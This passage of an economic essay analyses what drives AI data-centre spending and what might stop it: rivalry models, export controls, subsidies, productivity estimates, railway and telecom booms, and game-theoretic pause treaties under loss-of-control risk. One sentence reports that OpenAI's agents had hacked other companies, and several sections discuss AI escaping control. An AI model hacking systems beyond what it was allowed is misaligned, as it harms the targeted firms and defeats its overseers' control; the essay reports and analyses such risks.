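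Rivalry alone does not explain why spending should keep growing. In the basic model, four firms together spend three quarters of the prize, and even an unlimited number of rivals would spend no more than the whole prize. Beyond that limit, spending can rise only if the firms think the prize has grown. Analysts have raised their estimates of 2027 capital spending at the five hyperscalers by an average of 183 per cent since their first forecasts, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). If the number of rivals stays the same, the model can account for that increase only if the firms believe the prize is nearly three times as large. That belief has to come from something other than rivalry, chiefly from what the companies expect to earn by automating work. If they expected to earn less, the same rivalry would produce less spending.

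### Racing when everyone would rather slow down

Rivalry can also push companies into development they consider dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from slightly better technology against the added risk. Suppose a year's progress raises profit by 2 per cent for a monopolist and 5 per cent for a firm that can also take customers from a rival. If the yearly risk of disaster is 3 per cent, the monopolist stops but the rival firms continue.

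If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stand still. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, they may never stop.

In the model, the risk comes from developing more advanced technology rather than using it. A company could therefore stop training more powerful AI systems and still add chips to serve customers. The comparison with a monopolist applies to compute only to the extent that companies buy chips for training.

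Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that market size also affects whether companies expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In their model, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, they race for it even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

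There is some direct evidence that AI companies feel this pressure. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report his answer as "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers committed them to nothing, because nobody was offering such a pause.

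### What the companies say and do

Executives have described the pressure in terms similar to the model's. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Heffernan, 2026, *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*). On 3 December 2025, Amodei said that competition with other companies and with authoritarian countries creates "a lot of pressure to push things". Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was confident in his own company's plans but said, "I am worried about the world's compute buildout plans."

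Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on 18 September 2025 that in most earlier infrastructure booms "people take on too much debt" and many companies then fail. A year later, Meta's quarterly capital spending had nearly doubled. Andy Jassy of Amazon sounded more conventionally confident on 9 April 2026, when he denied that AI was overhyped or a bubble and said he expected attractive returns. All these executives need shareholders to accept the spending, so they have a reason to say they must not fall behind, whether or not that is why they are spending.

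The losses that companies risk by not investing may be better evidence. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest could lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Such spending can make sense for each company and still destroy value. Suppose a company would earn back only $80 billion of a $100 billion investment, but would lose $40 billion from its existing business if it stayed out while its rivals invested. It would invest, because losing $20 billion is better than losing $40 billion. If every company did the same, each would end up $20 billion worse off than if none had invested.

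Google's search business shows signs of this problem. The bank UBS says that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with AI, currently earns less than ordinary search, and that growth in search revenue has slowed even though the number of searches is growing at its fastest pace in five years (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, 2026). A company with no rivals in search would have a reason to introduce the less profitable product slowly, but Google has to consider that its users might get their answers elsewhere.

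Meta has kept spending on AI despite disapproval from investors. Its shares fell 6.1 per cent on 22 October 2026, the day after it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026). Meta may be continuing because it fears falling behind or because it is confident that the investors are wrong.

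But customer demand can explain part of the spending. Revenue at Google's cloud business rose 103 per cent in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Heffernan reports that demand has repeatedly exceeded the capacity Alphabet planned. A company with customers waiting would build more data centres even without a rival. The evidence fits a mixture of rivalry and customer demand, and nobody has measured how much of the spending each explains.

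### When rivals can copy the winner

The rivalry argument depends on the winner keeping its lead. If competitors can catch up within months, being first is worth much less. If a lead in AI earns $200 billion a year, a five-year lead is worth $1 trillion, and in the basic model four firms would spend a combined $750 billion to win it. A six-month lead is worth $100 billion, and they would spend only $75 billion.

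Open-weight models let those behind the leading developers catch up cheaply. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes as equal to the leading American models despite using far fewer resources. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that a country such as Japan could capture most of AI's economic value by running open-weight models efficiently, at a small fraction of the cost of building its own frontier models.

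*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the high cost of training was never really a barrier to competitors. Cloud companies invested in AI developers, which spent the money on computing from those same companies. The cloud companies gained from both the computing sales and the developers' rising valuations, so they benefited from training being expensive. This helps explain the spending of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but much less of the spending of Meta, which uses much of its computing itself.

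The four largest companies plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. Spending should have fallen after DeepSeek's release if cheap imitation had wiped out the expected profits. One likely reason it didn't is that the companies are competing to supply computing as well as to build the best model. An open-weight model still needs chips to run on, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to DeepSeek by predicting that cheaper AI would bring "exponentially more demand". If he is right, fast followers reduce profits for companies that develop models and increase them for companies that own data centres. Competition between the owners could still erode those profits, because one company's computing is a close substitute for another's.

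### Controls on where the chips go

Government policy affects which companies can buy chips, where they can install them and how soon they get power. A policy increases the world's total compute only if it eases whatever is in shortest supply. If that is power, a site with a quick grid connection lets owners run chips that would otherwise have waited. But if chips are scarce, a new data centre in one country takes them from another.

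American export controls mainly restrict who gets advanced chips. Until November 2026, exporters needed licences to send them to about 40 countries, or to Chinese companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close that gap, which took effect three days later.

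A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and it can cover chips already installed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 1,400 watts each, they would draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of what a one-gigawatt site draws, so the rule covers quite small operations.

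The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only companies that the US government has approved in advance.

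For now, these controls probably change who gets compute more than they reduce the total. A Malaysian data centre that loses a Chinese tenant can offer the same chips to somebody else, and if Nvidia may not ship a chip there, it can sell it to another customer on the waiting list. If supply caught up with demand, losing Chinese customers would reduce sales, and companies would build less.

An earlier rule took the shortage into account. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the bureau's presumption against selling certain chips to China with a case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and forbids exporters to divert factory capacity from chips meant for American users. China has shown little interest so far. On 20 November the US Treasury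 secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was the best chip China could buy, but that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Subsidies, permits and state-backed projects

Subsidies for chip factories can add to total compute if they persuade a manufacturer to build a plant it would otherwise have thought too risky. If the manufacturer would have built the plant in another country anyway, the subsidies only change its location. The American CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to make chips in the United States, in large part to reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan.

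China's subsidies are more likely to add compute. Its government has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They judge that China has enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make. Each additional chip could therefore be used immediately, while another state-backed data centre would add little without more chips. The extra supply is still small, since they estimate that in 2026 China will make only 1 or 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States.

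The Carnegie study also tests what makes a country attractive to data-centre developers. It models a 100-megawatt site in ten countries over a twelve-year life, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion to its owner. The table shows how much value the site loses when one condition changes.

| Change | Loss in value |
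|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, 60 per cent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Federal tax deductions for equipment spread over several years | $61 million |

The analysis relies mainly on public data, and its authors consider the pattern more reliable than any single figure. The pattern suggests that state tax breaks mostly affect where companies build data centres. An incentive worth 3.4 per cent of a profitable site's value will rarely change whether a company builds, but it can easily lead the company to choose one state over a similar one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that public money spent on cheaper electricity for data centres is probably wasted, because a site that can open will make enough money without it.

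Faster permits are more valuable, and they can add compute when power is scarce. Texas connects new power projects to its grid in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because the state lets them start before the grid operator has finished every upgrade. The AI Now Institute reports that in April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 federal sites where companies could build data centres quickly. If chips run short before power does, those sites will mainly compete with private ones for the same equipment.

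State-backed projects in the Gulf have a similar effect. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and a typical large site takes about 22 months from approval to operation. The study's estimates are 24 months for the United States and 42 for Germany. These figures leave out the effects of the war with Iran, which could slow construction in the Emirates. Electricity supply also limits how much of the build-out the Gulf can take. Ten gigawatts of data centres running all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or 11 per cent of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023. The region can supply power and money quickly, but it depends on American chips, so its data centres add to total computing capacity only when those chips would otherwise have sat unused elsewhere for lack of power.

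Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian countries, and that the build-out as a whole doesn't need to speed up. Their recommendations would probably speed it up anyway. If the United States, Europe and India all removed delays in permits and grid connections, many chips would come into use sooner, wherever they were installed.

### Public support and national security

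Government purchases of AI services would matter most when private demand was weak, because data centres would then have spare capacity and their owners would need a reason to keep building. The AI Now Institute argues that American policy already protects the industry by securing demand through procurement and encouraging further investment. In its view, AI companies want to become "too big to fail", which would leave the public to cover their losses. It compares the support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but considers AI a more speculative business with unproven public benefit.

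The institute argues, in part, that a collapse in AI would hurt ordinary investors because seven technology companies make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the seven include Apple and Tesla, and much of the group's value comes from phones, software, cars and advertising. The institute also cites Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre project, as an example of policy that supports investment, but the investors it names, OpenAI and SoftBank, are in the private sector. Its point about incentives is stronger. If lenders expect a rescue, they will charge less for risky loans, and companies will build more than they would with only their own investors' money at stake.

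However, a government rescue might not keep the build-out growing. The government could save the companies and keep their existing data centres open without paying for new ones.

Supporters of government help argue mostly from national security. A country that depends on foreign data centres could lose access to them in a crisis, and so could its armed forces. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting compute will have more say over how companies build and use AI. They also think a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, wants the United States to keep most advanced compute at home while encouraging other countries to build their AI on American infrastructure.

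These are good reasons to care where the chips are, but weaker reasons to want more of them everywhere, because military advantage depends largely on having more compute than an opponent. If the United States and China both doubled their compute, both would pay for it and neither would gain on the other. Governments compete here in the same way firms do, but they can make taxpayers cover losses that shareholders would refuse. A government frightened enough of falling behind could keep the build-out growing long after profits had disappointed, and market forces alone would then not be sustaining it.

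## The case that investors will end the build-out themselves

Shareholders and lenders, unlike governments, have no reason to keep funding data centres that lose money. Some economists and investors think AI will earn too little, or earn it too late, to repay the companies building it. They expect investors to stop funding the build-out even without a catastrophe or treaty.

In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford author argues that the bubble will burst and the only question is when. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so the author argues that even doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20 per cent. But 20 per cent of American output is about $6 trillion a year, and the article puts the cost of the build-out at $2.4 trillion. If AI companies kept a tenth of the gain, they would take in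 that much in four years. For the pessimists to be right, the gain would have to be much smaller, come late, or go almost entirely to customers.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made the best-known case that AI will bring only a small gain in productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when some tasks become cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

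| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of the economy | about 20% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on an affected task | 27% |
| Saving on the task's whole cost, of which labour is a little over half | 14.4% |
| Gain in productivity after ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

Acemoglu then lowers the result because the early experiments mostly tested easy tasks with clear answers. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives Acemoglu's current figure as 0.55 per cent. Total output would rise by a larger 1 to 1.5 per cent, because companies would also invest more. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he had not changed his mind by October.

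Investors need to know how much customers would pay, and a firm won't pay more for an assistant than the assistant saves it. If the 0.66 per cent applied to the whole world economy, which produces about $100 trillion a year, customers would save about $660 billion a year by the end of the decade. Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in a conversation published in November by the economist Krugman (2026) that the capital spending planned up to 2030 would need revenue of $2–3 trillion to justify it. On Acemoglu's figures, the industry could earn at most a third of that.

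Acemoglu accepts that the ceiling is much higher if AI replaces workers outright. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. So he and Shulman disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do.

### Which of his inputs have held up

The first input depends on how researchers define exposure to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which applies Acemoglu's framework to newer data, counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. But Acemoglu's 20 per cent still looks reasonable. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his inputs with those the AI company Anthropic used in January 2026, and both cover 18 to 20 per cent of the wage bill, although Acemoglu counted what AI could do and Anthropic counted what people used it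 for.

The next two inputs are more dated. Acemoglu took the 23 per cent from a study of computer vision, which interprets images and has different costs from a chatbot. Anthropic makes no such adjustment, because it treats people's use of AI for a task as evidence that using it is worthwhile. The time savings differ even more. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023 that Acemoglu used, a one-hour task took about 45 minutes with AI. In the conversations that Anthropic examined in late 2025, it took about six minutes.

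Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that its model Claude cut the time for a task by 80 per cent. From this, it projected that output per hour of work would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year if the whole economy adopted AI over ten years. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company later lowered this to 1.0–1.2 points to allow for tasks Claude fails at, and to 0.6–0.8 points when it also accounted for the parts of a job that AI can't speed up.

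Anthropic sells Claude, which itself estimated how long the tasks would take, and the company couldn't count the time people later spent checking the answers. It acknowledges that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56, 26 and 14 per cent, and sometimes a loss. Its lowest estimate still implies a productivity gain of about 4 to 5 per cent over ten years on Acemoglu's measure, which is six to eight times his figure.

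Worldwide, customers would then save $3.8–5.1 trillion a year. To reach Bernstein's $2–3 trillion, AI companies would have to collect between two fifths and four fifths of those savings. Strong competition makes that doubtful. Jason Furman, who also chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman that customers can easily switch AI models, so companies have little power to keep prices up. Krugman recalled that the biggest spenders of the dot-com years captured little of the gain from a very important technology. Investors could therefore lose money even if Acemoglu is much too pessimistic about productivity, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that stock prices may be based on too high an estimate of the suppliers' share of the gains.

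The gains may also come too late. In February 2026, the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation, according to Fortune (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford disagreed, noting that the American economy had kept growing in 2025 while adding only 181,000 jobs. Growth with so few new jobs suggests rising productivity, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

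Investors also have to wait longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI puts the lead time at one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three for investments of $10–30 billion. At $300 billion, a company would need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years, so it would have to guess what customers will want that far ahead.

### The cost of each step in capability

Better models could produce larger gains, but they need more compute. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much the extra compute helps. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone and others used one of 13 AI models. Those with AI finished faster, so they earned 81 per cent more per minute in basic pay, and expert graders gave their work higher marks.

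Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time a task took by 6.3 per cent. At that rate, halving the time through compute alone would take almost eleven tenfold increases. Merali attributes 44 per cent of the improvement over time to better methods. Using Acemoglu's framework but letting the models keep improving, he estimates that American productivity will probably rise by about 20 per cent over ten years. The forecast assumes that running the models stays cheap. It also extrapolates from short tasks, and the gains were much smaller when people had to use several tools to finish the work.

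Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI, gives an even higher figure. He told 80,000 Hours that halving an AI model's remaining error, a measure of how badly it predicts text, takes a million times as much compute. This means error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. The table applies his figure to a training run that costs $100 million, assuming the price of compute stays the same.

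| Compute multiplied by | Error remaining | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $100 million |
| 10 | 89% | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | 71% | $100 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | $100 trillion |

The last run would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips would lower that cost only slowly. If computation per dollar improved by 35 per cent a year, the rate Aschenbrenner gives, the cost of the same run would take 46 years to fall to $100 million.

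But customers pay for finished work, and the share of jobs a system finishes can rise much faster than the error falls. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of jobs. Halving its mistakes raises that to 61 per cent, and cutting them by nine tenths raises it to 90 per cent. A firm might pay nothing for the first system and a great deal for the last, because only the last could work without somebody checking every job.

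The record so far supports this reply. Merali notes that training compute grew about ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025. By Ord's rule, that increase would have cut the error by only 37 per cent. Yet OpenAI, which had almost no paying customers for GPT-2, now sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. Better methods and products explain some of that growth. Furman also thinks older models already meet most people's needs, so the next ten-thousandfold increase might add less. He compares the newest models to cars that can go 1,000 miles an hour, which only racing drivers would want.

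In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord also examines the cost of running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He uses data from METR, which tracks the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work it replaced on 45-minute tasks, but $120 an hour, the same as a software engineer, on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. GPT-5 also failed at the two-hour tasks about half the time.

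These figures are rough, because some of the OpenAI prices are METR's estimates, which Ord suspects are too high. They also describe models from 2025. If the pattern has continued, long tasks create enormous demand for chips, but only while customers will pay. Once an agent costs as much as the engineer it replaces, its owner has to wait for cheaper compute or better methods before selling much more of its work.

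### What happens if spending stops growing

Investors could slow the build-out just by putting in the same amount of money each year instead of more. Between 2024 and 2026, the four largest companies' capital spending grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If each dollar also bought 35 per cent more computation every year, the compute they added each year grew by a factor of 2.3, doubling about every 10 months. With flat spending, only the 35 per cent growth would remain, and annual additions would double every 28 months, about a third of the recent pace.

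Growth in the stock of computing capacity would slow more gradually. If no chips retired, the stock would grow by 76 per cent in the first year of flat spending, 58 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. So flat budgets would disprove the stronger version of the claim only if people measured the build-out in dollars. The capacity added each year would keep rising, and would shrink only if spending fell by more than 26 per cent a year. If chip prices rose, a smaller fall in spending would be enough.

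Investors would have to withdraw almost completely to stop the stock of AI chips from growing. If purchases had doubled every year and chips lasted six years, the number of chips retired in the next year would be only about 3 per cent of the number bought in the past year. Even if owners then cut purchases by 90 per cent, the stock would keep growing for two years.

Slower growth in compute could also weaken the reason to invest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of the tasks that agents can complete depends on compute and better methods. In the model, better methods depend partly on investment in compute, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The growth rate of task length is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If task length had been doubling every seven months, cutting compute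 growth to about a third of its previous rate would lengthen the doubling time to around 20 months. Companies would then wait much longer for products that might bring investors back.

The model rules out AI systems improving their own software fast enough to speed up progress without more chips. If they could do that, capabilities and revenue might keep growing on a flat budget.

### Efficiency and the demand for chips

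A company that learns to run an AI model on half the chips can buy fewer chips or sell more AI. Its choice depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If each chip does *k* times as much work and the price of AI falls in proportion, the number of chips needed is multiplied by *k*^(*ε* − 1), where *ε* is the elasticity. The table uses a *k* of 10, roughly the gain Meta expects for Muse within a year.

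| Elasticity | AI use multiplied by | Chips needed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

Shulman estimates that, historically, each doubling of compute brought a fifth of a doubling in revenue. If customers were responding only to price, that implies an elasticity of 1.25, which would mean that efficiency raises the demand for chips, though not by much. But the population and the economy also grew over those decades, so the true response to price was probably weaker.

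Investors feared twice in 2026 that more efficient AI would reduce demand for chips, according to Investing News Network (2026). Early in the year, Google Research released TurboQuant, a way to run AI models with far less memory, and shares in memory-chip makers fell. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3, and chip shares fell again, as they had after DeepSeek's release in 2025.

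Demand held up after both scares. In July, a few months after TurboQuant, Amazon raised its spending plan, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Google's cloud business kept growing fast in the quarter that began with Kimi K3's release. Nvidia then reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

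The figures show that efficiency didn't cause a sudden collapse in demand, but they can't show that it increased demand, because buyers had ordered many of those chips before the new methods appeared. Customers were also still waiting for capacity, so when one company freed up chips, another could use them straight away. The effect of efficiency will be easier to judge once supply catches up with demand.

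### Railways and telecoms

Investors have ended two comparable construction booms. In Britain in the 1840s, railway companies sold shares for a small deposit and asked for the rest in instalments as they built. Share prices peaked in 1845, then fell as interest rates rose and the companies called in the instalments. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or roughly 7 per cent of national output. The four American technology companies plan to spend the equivalent of about 2.4 per cent of American output in 2026, though some of that money goes abroad.

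A financial crisis in 1847 made the instalments even harder to pay. By the early 1850s, railway spending had fallen to roughly a quarter of its peak, and it stayed far below the peak for the rest of the decade. Companies built only about two-thirds of the lines Parliament had approved, but passengers and freight filled those lines. Stronger companies took over many weaker ones.

The American telecom boom followed a similar course after a 1996 law opened the market to new competitors. Telecom companies roughly doubled their annual capital spending, to more than $100 billion in 2000, partly because they believed forecasts of internet traffic that were far too high. When revenue fell short, share prices dropped and indebted companies could no longer borrow. Spending had roughly halved by 2003 and did not regain its peak that decade. Croucher notes that many of the builders went bankrupt, but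 that demand eventually caught up with the networks. Internet companies bought or leased unused fibre cheaply and later used it to carry video and other traffic.

Both booms ended without a catastrophe or an international agreement. If AI spending followed the same path, it would fall by half or more and stay down for years, and the stronger version of the claim would be false even if compute were measured in operations. Construction could continue for some time after investors turned against it, as it did for two years after British railway shares peaked, and today's companies are bound by the contracts they have signed. It is therefore too early to tell from their spending how the stock market's sharp fall in November 2026 will affect the build-out.

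AI chips are less durable than railway lines and fibre, which could sit unused for years until customers came. The chips last about six years, so a slump as long as either the railway or the fibre one would outlast most of them. Whoever bought the sites cheaply would mainly get buildings and grid connections, and would have to buy new chips to make full use of them.

### Betting on a small chance

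Furman argues that investors might keep paying when they think they will probably lose money. If an AI company has a small chance of dominating much of the economy, its shares could be worth buying even if the bet fails 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a $100 billion investment has a 90 per cent chance of returning $50 billion and a 10 per cent chance of returning $1 trillion. The average return is $145 billion, so a shareholder who can afford the risk should invest.

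A lender should refuse the same project. At 8 per cent interest, a lender can get back at most $108 billion after a year, however well the company does, and the average repayment is about $56 billion. Higher interest would hardly help, because the company can't pay it in the nine cases where the project fails. When the largest companies paid for construction from their own cash, a small chance of an enormous profit could justify it. The more they borrow, the more the build-out depends on lenders, who don't share in that profit.

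## The case that only an agreement between governments would stop it

A financial slump could hold back construction for years, but building would resume once investors expected profits again. A temporary delay does little to reassure people who think more capable AI could kill everyone. They argue that governments must agree on a limit, because markets reward whoever builds such AI and a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival. They disagree among themselves about how strict the limit should be.

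### A halt or a slower pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a halt. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence means AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to give such a system the goals its developers intend.

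In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), four of the institute's researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafted a treaty that could last for decades. They say even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it, but admit that governments were not yet willing to sign.

Others want to slow down without stopping. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had just hacked other companies, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

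Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
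3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what it does but doesn't slow it down. The second step would need an exemption from American competition law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

In November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks on its own, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay shows that a company will give up some of its lead for safety, but a six-week delay is a much smaller step than dropping out of the race.

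Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though in January he had backed the idea of one that every competitor joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. One of Amodei's three reasons against pausing, the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, would disappear if those states paused too. The other two, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain.

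In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is a reason to want governments to decide, whatever pace they choose.

### Two payoff tables

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the technology, which harms both countries equally.

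The tables below apply their formulas to two equally capable countries. A safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss nothing. Countries that pause still finish eventually, so if both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected score of 50 points. A country that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

In the first table, losing control costs each country 100 points, as much as a safe win would bring.

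| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A 6, B 57 |
| **A races** | A 57, B 6 | A 28, B 28 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (57 instead of 50) or races (28 instead of 6). The same is true for B, so both race and get 28 points each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second table, losing control costs 400 points.

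| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A −31, B 20 |
| **A races** | A 20, B −31 | A −18, B −18 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, because racing would bring only 20 points. But if A expects B to race, it will race too, because racing would bring −18 points and pausing −31. It is stable for both countries to pause or for both to race, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

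The technology and the chance of disaster are the same in both tables. Only the harm from the disaster differs, and no government has measured that harm, so each has to act on what it believes. The first table applies if both governments think a loss of control would resemble a severe industrial accident, and the second applies if they think it could end civilisation. With these inputs, the situation changes from the first table to the second when the harm passes about 159 points. Above about 887 points, a country would pause even while its rival raced.

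In the second table, an agreement mainly has to convince each side that the other will stop. In the first, it must also make cheating unprofitable. A country that races while the other pauses gains about 7 extra points, so a penalty larger than that would be enough if it were certain to follow. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

Whether both sides would accept a pause also depends on what they believe is at stake in winning. If the loser shared some of the benefits, and so received 30 points from a safe loss, the threshold at which both would accept a pause would fall from 159 to 81. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump: "Whoever wins AI, wins." A president who believes that will demand much stronger evidence of danger before he stops.

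An agreement to pause is harder to reach when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and losing control is scored as a loss of 200 points. The leader would then pause even if its rival raced, but the rival would race even if the leader paused, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Cutting off the rival's chips would make it less likely to win, but in this model a wider gap also makes it harder to persuade the rival to stop. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which combines talks with China and tighter chip controls.

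*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't encourage restraint, because a country that waits suffers just as much if its rival loses control, and its waiting doesn't make that less likely. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because, in their model, two countries that pause together remove the danger. Fear of AI may therefore do little to make a country pause on its own, but give it a strong reason to want an agreement.

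### The terms of the draft agreement

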